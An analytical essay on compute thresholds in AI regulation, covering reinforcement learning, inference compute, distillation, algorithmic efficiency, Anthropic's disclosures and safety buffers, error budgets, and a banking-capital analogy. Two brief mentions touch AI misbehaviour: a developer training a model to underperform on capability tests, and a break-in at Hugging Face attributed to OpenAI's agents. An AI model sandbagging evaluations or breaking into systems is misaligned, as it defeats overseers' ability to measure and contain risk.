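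The laws count RL as training compute, so adding it moves a model closer to the threshold, but the added compute can be tiny compared with the gain in capability. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 5 percent for RL. The total is 9.45 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold, even if the model has improved as much as o3 did. If developers use a much larger share of their compute for RL, more of their models will cross the threshold because of it.

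Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they offer no experiment to support this judgement.

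### Compute spent on answers

Some of o3's 22 points come from long reasoning, which takes compute every time somebody uses the model. This inference compute does not count toward a threshold, but the compute used to generate text during RL does, because that is part of training.

There are practical reasons to leave inference compute out of a threshold. The total depends on how many people use the model, so a developer can't estimate it before training starts. It is also a poor measure of risk, because a harmless chatbot with a billion users could use more compute than any training run, while someone planning a cyberattack might need only a few thousand answers. A limit on compute per answer wouldn't depend on the number of users, but one model can have many compute settings, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like.

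The most direct estimate of how much training long reasoning can replace is from Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that the whole shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with much higher inference costs. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, performs like a conventional model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. The figure combines the effects of RL and longer answers, so it doesn't show how much training compute extra inference alone can replace.

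Google's Minerva models allow a cleaner calculation. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter version with a majority vote over 256 solutions beat the 540-billion-parameter version with a single solution by about 10 points. The larger model had used about 8 times as much training compute. If the solutions were equally long, the smaller model used about 29 times as much inference compute per problem:

(256 × 62) / (1 × 540) ≈ 29

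On this test, 29 times the inference compute more than made up for an eightfold shortfall in training. Voting works well on problems with a single short answer, but it would help less with an essay or a long piece of software.

Returns on extra compute can also be poor. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, announced in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that o3 had scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent. The extra compute did roughly halve the number of failures, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs every step of a task to succeed.

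The developer also does not control inference compute. A user can sample a model hundreds of times, or give it a larger inference budget, long after the developer has reported a final FLOP count.

### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next at each position in a text. In distillation, a smaller model can learn from the probability a parent model assigns to every possible token. After "The capital of Australia is", it learns that "Canberra" is right and that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "Tuesday". The parent can also write worked solutions, which the smaller model trains on as ordinary text. The parent has already used a lot of compute to extract patterns from messy data, and the smaller model gets many of those patterns in a cleaner form.

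Leaving the parent's training out of the smaller model's total, as the European rules do, can completely change how efficient a small model looks.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's earlier Flan-UL2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with about one-fiftieth of the training compute (2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, compared with about 1.3 × 10^23). The comparison comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which looked for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent after correcting for guessing. Flan-UL2 was the earliest of these.

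Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original. The original had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. Counting this parent model, Minitron needed nearly six times as much compute as Flan-UL2. It is reasonable to include the parent when measuring all the compute behind Minitron, and to exclude it when measuring what each further small model needed once the parent existed. A regulator would see only the compute used to train the small model.

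Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has. If the larger model's training run exceeded the threshold, regulators have at least had a chance to learn what that model can do. But they get no such warning about a smaller model that another company trains on its answers.

### Better training methods

Researchers usually describe improvements in training methods with a simple formula:

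effective compute = compute × g^t

Here t is the number of years since some starting date, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. If g is 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2023.

A regulator can estimate the compute needed to match a fixed capability after t years by dividing the original compute by g^t, where g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. At g = 3, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. At that rate, by October 2026 a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from the time of Biden's October 2023 executive order with less compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

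Estimates of g vary a lot. The figure of about 3 covers only pretraining and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 230 language models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improvements contribute another factor of 3 a year, which would make g about 9. Mertens and colleagues' results imply about 3.5, if their 7.5-fold gain is spread over the roughly 20 months between the middles of their first and last periods.

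*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct comparisons of models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. The annual savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, and the highest estimate is hard to believe. It implies that a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 6 × 10^20 two years later, less compute than some hobbyists could buy.

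| Source of the estimate | g | Compute needed two years later for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.8 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, gains shared by all developers | About 3.5 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.8 years |
| Pretraining and Anthropic's post-training estimate together | About 9 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 year |
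| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | About 10 | 10^24 | 1 year |

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing one part of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain a total gain of less than a factor of 100, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

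Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains in the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when they extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, it reached a factor of 352.

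Correcting Kaplan's advice on model size and data gave another scale-dependent gain, by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88 percent of the improvement the researchers could account for, which totaled a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the gains.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from very small models, so it deserves the same suspicion as any other estimate from a fitted curve. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the two changes still explained most of the gain. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

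Mertens and colleagues' separate regressions for the larger and smaller models of major developers provide some support for scale dependence. Their coefficients imply that shared improvements were worth a factor of about 51 among the larger models and 1.7 among the smaller ones over the same period. Each group had only 61 models, and the smaller models' gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

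If the gains do depend on scale, new methods help a developer working near 10^26 FLOP much more than someone with a few hundred chips, which is mildly reassuring about small, unmonitored projects. Scale dependence would also make g a poor forecasting tool, because its value would depend on which old model the researcher starts from.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow larger every year. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient annually when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of 2. A regulator needs to know how much less compute it will take next year to match today's models, and a growth rate measured against a design from 2012 could greatly overstate that reduction.

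### The Claude disclosure

Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the clearest evidence so far that frontier models can fall below the American threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also expects progress to speed up, even without much larger runs, as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

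His original wording left open whether the figure covered only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he later clarified on X that the figure includes post-training and RL. Adding RL compute therefore won't push those models over the threshold, which rules out the easiest way to reconcile his statement with the law.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the ones below the threshold. It is also unclear whether his count for a model distilled from a larger Claude includes any of the larger model's compute. An 8-bit FLOP counts the same as a 16-bit one, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast, so two runs with equal FLOP counts may have used quite different amounts of hardware.

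"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement could be true even if the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26. He thinks the models below that threshold are likely Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If he is right, the American laws still cover Anthropic's strongest models.

Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how little outsiders know. Working partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, he had guessed that Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each:

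6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After McCandlish's statement he revised this to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both guesses seemed reasonable given the public evidence, but they are on opposite sides of the American threshold. An outside estimate therefore can't replace a developer's own count, at least for models whose compute is within a small factor of the threshold.

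backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might now be enough. Nesov replied that it depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then save a factor of 3, matching it would still take 10^26. Both of those numbers are guesses.

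McCandlish had some motive to say this, since Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 and benefits from a reputation for efficient training. But he also said that the lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', and that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He is less convincing about other companies, because he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see their training figures. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, but that incident involved OpenAI's agents.

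### How much compute still explains

It would be a mistake to conclude that compute no longer matters. Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and asked how much of the difference in their MMLU-Pro scores came from compute. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the benchmark score and C is training compute. The left side straightens the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own methods (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the remainder captures what is specific to each model. The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

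Compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5. They attributed 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the second's to compute. The compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold between the two, so the effects of better methods were small by comparison. They calculated that the extra compute alone was more than enough to explain the whole improvement.

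Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. The developer explained about 14 percent, and 47 percent was left over as differences between individual models. Frontier models stand out mainly because they use so much more compute than the rest, but most models in the sample differ in compute by far less than a factor of 5,000.

The frontier result also has two weaknesses. The first is that OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and McCandlish's statement shows how wrong such estimates can be. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the closed models that depended on such estimates, compute remained the main source of frontier progress. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that they left out reasoning models, including o1, because they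 had no data on inference compute. When they added o1 and nine other reasoning models, compute mattered less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Epoch AI's work on combining benchmarks suggests a larger role for better methods. The best models improved by about 0.6 units of capability a year, according to Epoch AI, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a median improvement of about 0.4 units a year among models trained with the same amount of compute. If both figures are on the same scale, as they appear to be, roughly two-thirds of the progress would have happened without larger runs. That estimate is very uncertain because the 0.4 figure comes from few models.

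Part of the disagreement may be impossible to settle with this kind of data, because developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. A regression has trouble separating the effects of two things that rise together. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the gains from better methods would also never have appeared without the larger runs.

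Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer differed widely in efficiency even after allowing for release date, which is probably the most useful result for a compute threshold. Models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to get the same score, and 186 times as much on difficult mathematics problems.

If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 41 can be converted into probabilities. Of two conventional models from the same developer and period, the one with three times the compute would score higher about 70 percent of the time. With ten times the compute, the gap between the European threshold and the higher American one, it would score higher about 87 percent of the time, and with a hundred times, about 99 percent. The probabilities would be lower for models from different developers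 or different years, and a threshold has to apply across both.

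## How much confidence a threshold deserves

A regulator could tolerate some errors from ranking models by compute when choosing which to test, but probably not when deciding which to ban.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus on compute thresholds. Some researchers favour them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would accept them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave one of the fullest defences of thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold.

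### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a threshold for a fairly modest purpose, to decide which models a regulator hears about and which developers must test their models. Most safeguards would then depend on the test results. A regulator could require some precautions at the threshold, such as strong cybersecurity, as long as the developer could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment.

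The case for compute thresholds depends as much on practicality as on prediction. A capability test is a better guide to danger, but it needs a finished model, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. Compute is harder to fake, because a developer that keeps its methods fixed can't use less of it without getting a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules mostly don't apply to small companies.

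*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, supports the point about timing. If a developer learns only after release that a law applies to it, the law can hardly require it to have handled its training data carefully. But the report gives less support to the idea that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. They may need to monitor the developer's computers to do so, whereas they can check a test result by repeating the test on the finished model. The report concludes that thresholds should not rely on training compute alone.

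### Hooker's objections

At the time, Hooker headed the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, which summarised her essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

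These comparisons use parameter counts, so they exaggerate the problem for a compute threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 180 billion if it trains on 22.5 times as much text. Small models have often trained on far more text per parameter, so the gap in compute can be much smaller than the gap in parameters.

Hooker's argument about forecasting is stronger. To justify a particular number, legislators need to know which dangerous abilities will appear at which amounts of compute, often several orders of magnitude ahead. Hooker points out that researchers are worst at this kind of forecast and often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. She accepts that some abilities are more predictable, citing work in which code generation scaled fairly smoothly over ten orders of magnitude.

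Hooker uses the biology threshold in Biden's executive order as an example. It was set at 10^23 operations, and the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six. Hooker saw no sign that models of this size were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the biology threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data. The model would then fall under the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher.

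She also argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities like birth weight, which follow a stable bell curve, while the compute used for AI models is heavily skewed and changes quickly. The change matters more than the skew, because a fixed threshold could work well for a skewed quantity if its relation to danger stayed the same.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts as models change, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. An index that includes test scores would probably measure danger better, but nobody could calculate it before training. It could be used after the early compute trigger that Heim and Koessler want, but could not replace it.

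### How the two arguments have aged

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws. They noted, correctly, that both the executive order and the AI Act told officials to update the thresholds, but updating has proved harder in practice. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to revise its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

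Both sides of the debate over thresholds cite an estimate that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust thresholds. Heim and Koessler expect such gains to have a limit, and think the gains are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

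OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although OpenAI has not published either figure. This result and o3's lead over the much larger GPT-4.5 are good evidence that the forecast about leapfrogging was wrong, at least for reasoning.

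Later results have also weakened their advice to count only pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Heim has since moved closer to Hooker's view of fixed thresholds. He co-wrote a 2025 study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that proposes regular reviews and a threshold that adjusts over time.

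Hooker's forecasts have a mixed record as well. She warned that models deserving scrutiny would fall below fixed thresholds as methods improved, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models largely supports this. She also worried that thresholds set too high would have no practical effect, but Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon exceed the European one.

The best evidence against Hooker is Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. In their data, a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, while the most efficient developers got at most about 61 times as much from each FLOP as small developers did. Hooker restates her case in *On the slow death of scaling*, a newer paper that Dubach (2026) describes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. The disagreement continues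 partly because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which provide much of the evidence for Hooker's view.

Heim and Koessler are more convincing than Hooker about what a threshold is for, but Hooker is more convincing about how long any particular number will last. Epoch AI similarly calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy, but expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, so compute is still useful for choosing which models to examine.

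### Ordering

Regulators who use compute to rank models by broad capability should have high confidence in the ranking when the models date from the same time and differ in compute by about a hundredfold. Their confidence should be moderate when the difference is tenfold, and low when the models are years apart.

The table gives rough odds for conventional models from different developers, based on the spread of efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured. Microsoft and Nvidia each measured about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but both have trained small models on larger models' outputs. Excluding them leaves eight major developers, which range from about 2 to 23 times as efficient as small developers, with a standard deviation of 0.30 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. Individual models vary further, by about 0.63 orders of magnitude on the broad test and 0.89 on difficult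 mathematics. The odds depend on the assumptions that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that training methods improve threefold each year.

| Comparison | Chance that the model with 10 times the compute scores higher | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Broad test, same date | 84% | 98% |
| Broad test, larger model two years older | 52% | 86% |
| Difficult mathematics, same date | 78% | 93% |
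| Difficult mathematics, larger model two years older | 51% | 79% |

Two years of better methods almost cancel a tenfold advantage in compute. Actual scores show the same pattern. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that accuracy rose with compute, but that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones that had used the same amount.

Ranking models is also less reliable for a particular skill than for general ability. When Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its capabilities index, the median correlation was 0.90, which means the index accounts for 81 percent of the variation in a benchmark's scores. The lowest correlation was 0.46, or 21 percent of the variation. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because each benchmark is also an input to the index. A regulator who correctly identifies the most capable models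 overall could still miss the one that is best at finding security holes or designing a pathogen.

### Location

Confidence that a compute threshold marks the point where any specific danger begins should be low. Legislators did not derive 10^25 or 10^26 from measurements of a dangerous ability. Forecasts have also worked poorly for tasks that smaller models never complete, and these probably include many of the dangerous tasks.

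We can be fairly confident that the European threshold fell near the most advanced models in 2023, because legislators only had to observe how much compute those models used, not predict the level at which a danger would begin. The threshold gives little indication of how much compute the leading models use in 2026.

### Stability

We should have very little confidence that a fixed compute threshold will still correspond to the same capabilities after several years. Published estimates of how fast training methods improve imply that the compute needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of about 4 to 100 in two years.

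*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold can restrain dangerous AI only while no model that developers can train below it is dangerous. More inference compute makes this condition less likely to hold, even if training methods stop improving. *Beyond Training* suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning could reduce the training compute needed for some capabilities from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and the tenfold estimate for the whole shift to reasoning models is better supported.

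### An illustrative error budget

Suppose a regulator estimates how much training compute a model needs to acquire a dangerous ability. The table lists four reasons the estimate could be wrong for a particular developer at a single date. The size of each error is an illustrative standard deviation, and the last column gives a measured figure for comparison.

| Source of error | Orders of magnitude | Factor | For comparison |
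|---|---|---|---|
| Where the capability appears | 0.3 | 2.0 | Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average |
| Differences in efficiency between developers | 0.3 | 2.0 | Eight major developers in Mertens and colleagues' data had a spread of 0.30 |
| Counting the compute | 0.2 | 1.6 | The European Commission accepts a margin of 30 percent |
| How well tests draw out the ability | 0.2 | 1.6 | Majority voting made up for an eightfold difference in training compute on MATH |

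Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is smaller than their sum. The usual method is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = √0.26 ≈ 0.5

Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2 either way. If the estimate is 10^25 FLOP and the errors follow a bell curve, the true figure has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. A 95 percent range would run from about 10^24 to 10^26.

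Several of these inputs are optimistic. The figure for developers describes their average efficiency, but a regulator has to deal with individual models. Adding the spread of 0.63 for individual models raises the total to about 0.8, a factor of 6.5. That total may be too pessimistic for frontier models, since the sample includes many small and specialised ones. The allowance for testing assumes that evaluators use nearly the same prompts, tools and reasoning budgets as a determined attacker. If they don't, the error could easily be several times larger.

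The calculation also assumes that the errors have separate causes. A new method of reinforcement learning could let an ability appear at lower compute, help some developers more than others, and make evaluators' usual tests outdated. All three would make the regulator's estimate too high, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling. If every pair of errors in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the total error would be 0.8 orders of magnitude. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 1.0, or a factor of ten.

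An undetected break in the curve is harder to include in the error budget, because the earlier data may fit perfectly. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a break that moves the capability by 1.5 orders of magnitude. Including it raises the typical error from 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. That average is misleading, because the original budget is about right in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth the break throws the estimate off by a further factor of about 30. Nobody knows the real probability or size of such a break, so a regulator can't know how much to add to the budget.

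### Missing a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one

A threshold can miss a dangerous model below it or burden a harmless one above it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, argue that rules based on FLOP will always produce both errors. They still prefer a clear numerical test to a vague one with many parts, which they think would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

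The direction of the mistake depends on how the curve fails.

| What happens | Likely mistake | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The curve steepens and an ability arrives early | Missing a dangerous model | Models below the threshold already have the ability |
| The curve flattens and an ability arrives late | Burdening a harmless model | Models above the threshold still lack the ability |
| Performance falls with scale and then recovers | Missing a dangerous model | A fit to the falling part wrongly suggests that larger models will stay incapable |
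| Safe behaviour gets worse as capability improves | Missing a dangerous model | A forecast of capability alone underestimates the risk |
| Training methods improve | Missing a dangerous model | The same ability takes less compute each year |
| Developers differ widely in efficiency | Both | Efficient developers reach the ability below the threshold, while inefficient ones pass it without the ability |

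Harmless models can also end up above a threshold even when the curve is right, because more developers can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators will have less time to examine each one. Better methods will also let dangerous models fall below the thresholds, so the thresholds can capture more harmless models and miss more dangerous ones at the same time.

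The harm from regulating harmless models includes what developers do to avoid the rules. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that some may stop training just below the threshold, even when more training would make the model less error-prone. This is plausible, but they give no example.

A larger error in the estimate makes a compute threshold more likely to miss models that have a dangerous ability and to catch models that lack it. Suppose a regulator's best estimate is that the ability appears at 10^26 FLOP. With an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has about a 1 in 40 chance of having the ability, and a model trained with 10^27 has the same chance of lacking it. With an error of 0.8, both chances rise to about 1 in 9.

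## Setting the number with a margin for error

A regulator who expects a dangerous ability to appear at 10^26 FLOP has good reason to set the threshold lower, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. This leaves a margin for error, much as engineers rate a bridge for less weight than they think it can carry. But a lower threshold also covers more developers whose models lack the ability.

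### A worked example

Suppose the estimate has an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the rough total from the error budget, and the error follows a bell curve. The chance that the ability appears below the threshold, where the law does not require anyone to look for it, is:

chance = Φ((log T − 26) / 0.5)

T is the threshold in FLOP, the logarithm is base 10, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If T is 10^26, the chance is 50 percent. It falls to 16 percent at 10^25.5 (about 3.2 × 10^25), one standard deviation below the estimate, and to about 2 percent at 10^25, two standard deviations below.

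A tenfold margin is therefore fairly safe on the day the law takes effect, but it shrinks as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, near the middle of the published estimates, the compute at which the regulator should expect the ability falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If the threshold stays at 10^25, the chance of missing the ability rises from 2 percent at the start to 15 percent after one year and 46 percent after two.

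The curve might also have a break that the earlier data did not reveal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of one that makes the ability appear at a tenth of the expected compute. If the break is real, the ability is now expected at exactly 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold there has a 50 percent chance of missing it. The overall chance on the first day is:

0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 7%

The table gives the chance that the ability appears below each of four thresholds.

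| Threshold | First day | After one year | After two years | First day, with a possible break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 50% | 83% | 97% | 55% |
| 10^25.5 | 16% | 48% | 82% | 23% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 15% | 46% | 7% |
| 10^24.5 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 2% |

Paying for better forecasts would help a regulator only a little, because drift and breaks matter more here than the error in the fit, and a better fit to old data corrects neither. Suppose more training runs and more careful tests cut the error in half, to 0.25 orders of magnitude. With a threshold of 10^25, the chance of missing the ability after two years would fall only from 46 to 43 percent, and the chance of missing it on the first day, allowing for a possible break, only from 7 to 5 percent.

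A wider margin helps with drift. To keep the chance of a miss at about 2 percent for two years, the regulator would have to start at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a hundred times lower than the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of that margin allows for the error and the other half for two years of better methods. The rate of improvement is also uncertain. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the two-year chance of a miss is 21 percent if methods improve twofold each year and 87 percent if they improve sixfold.

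### Anthropic's safety buffer

AI companies have faced a similar problem in deciding how often to test a model as they scale it up. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute rises as methods improve, so this schedule accounted for that progress, which a threshold in plain FLOP cannot do. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, in case fine-tuning or new tools had made an existing model more capable.

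Anthropic's policy added a safety buffer by aiming for tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times its effective compute to gain the dangerous ability. A model that barely passed could then have its effective compute increased fourfold before its next tests and still need 1.5 times that new amount to gain the ability.

That remaining factor is 0.18 orders of magnitude. If Anthropic's estimate of the distance had an error of 0.5, as in the worked example, a model that only just passed would have a 6 percent chance of already having the ability and a 36 percent chance of having it by the next round. Most models would pass by a wider margin, but the buffer was thin for a forecast of this kind.

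The October 2024 version kept the fourfold figure as one sign that a model needed a full assessment, and lengthened the time interval from three months to six. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal staff forecasts of whether more training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities would change the results before the next assessment. The third version, from February 2026, relies heavily on risk reports published every three to six months.

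Anthropic (2026) took a similar approach in the Advanced AI Framework, a law it proposed in June. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and document any newly released model that is materially more capable in a risky area, regardless of how much its compute increased. Judging whether a model is materially more capable can take account of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which a multiple of compute captures poorly. But outsiders would find it harder to hold a company to that judgement than to the earlier fixed factor of six.

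### How bank regulators responded to failed forecasts

Bank regulators have used a margin that grows when forecasts fail. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. The main input was value at risk, the loss a bank expected to exceed on only 1 percent of trading days. Each bank had to hold capital of at least three times its recent average value at risk, calculated for losses over ten days.

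Supervisors then compared the bank's one-day forecasts with what happened on about 250 trading days, a procedure called backtesting. If the model was accurate, losses should have exceeded the forecast on two or three of those days. If they exceeded it on five or more, the bank's multiplier normally went up, and at ten it reached four, so the bank needed a third more capital for the same forecast. When the count was between five and nine, supervisors could excuse some of the failures if the bank had a good explanation.

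The 2008 financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the forecasts. Value at risk is the loss at which the worst 1 percent of days begins, but it does not measure how bad those days are, and many banks had estimated it from a calm period. In 2009 the Committee added a second calculation based on a period of severe stress. Its 2016 standard, revised in 2019, replaced value at risk in this capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. Expected shortfall is also based on a stressed period.

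The newer standard still raises the multiplier when forecasts fail, and still uses value at risk to count the failures.

| Days on which losses exceeded the forecast | Multiplier in the 1996 rule | Multiplier in the newer standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The newer multipliers are smaller partly because they apply to a more demanding measure of loss. The standard also tests individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 failures in a year at the 1 percent level must use a standard formula instead of its own model.

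An AI law could widen its margin in the same way. Suppose it sets the threshold one order of magnitude below the estimate and widens that margin by a third if a model below the threshold turns out to have the ability. The threshold would then move from 10^25 to about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, without a new debate about whether the forecasters had been unlucky.

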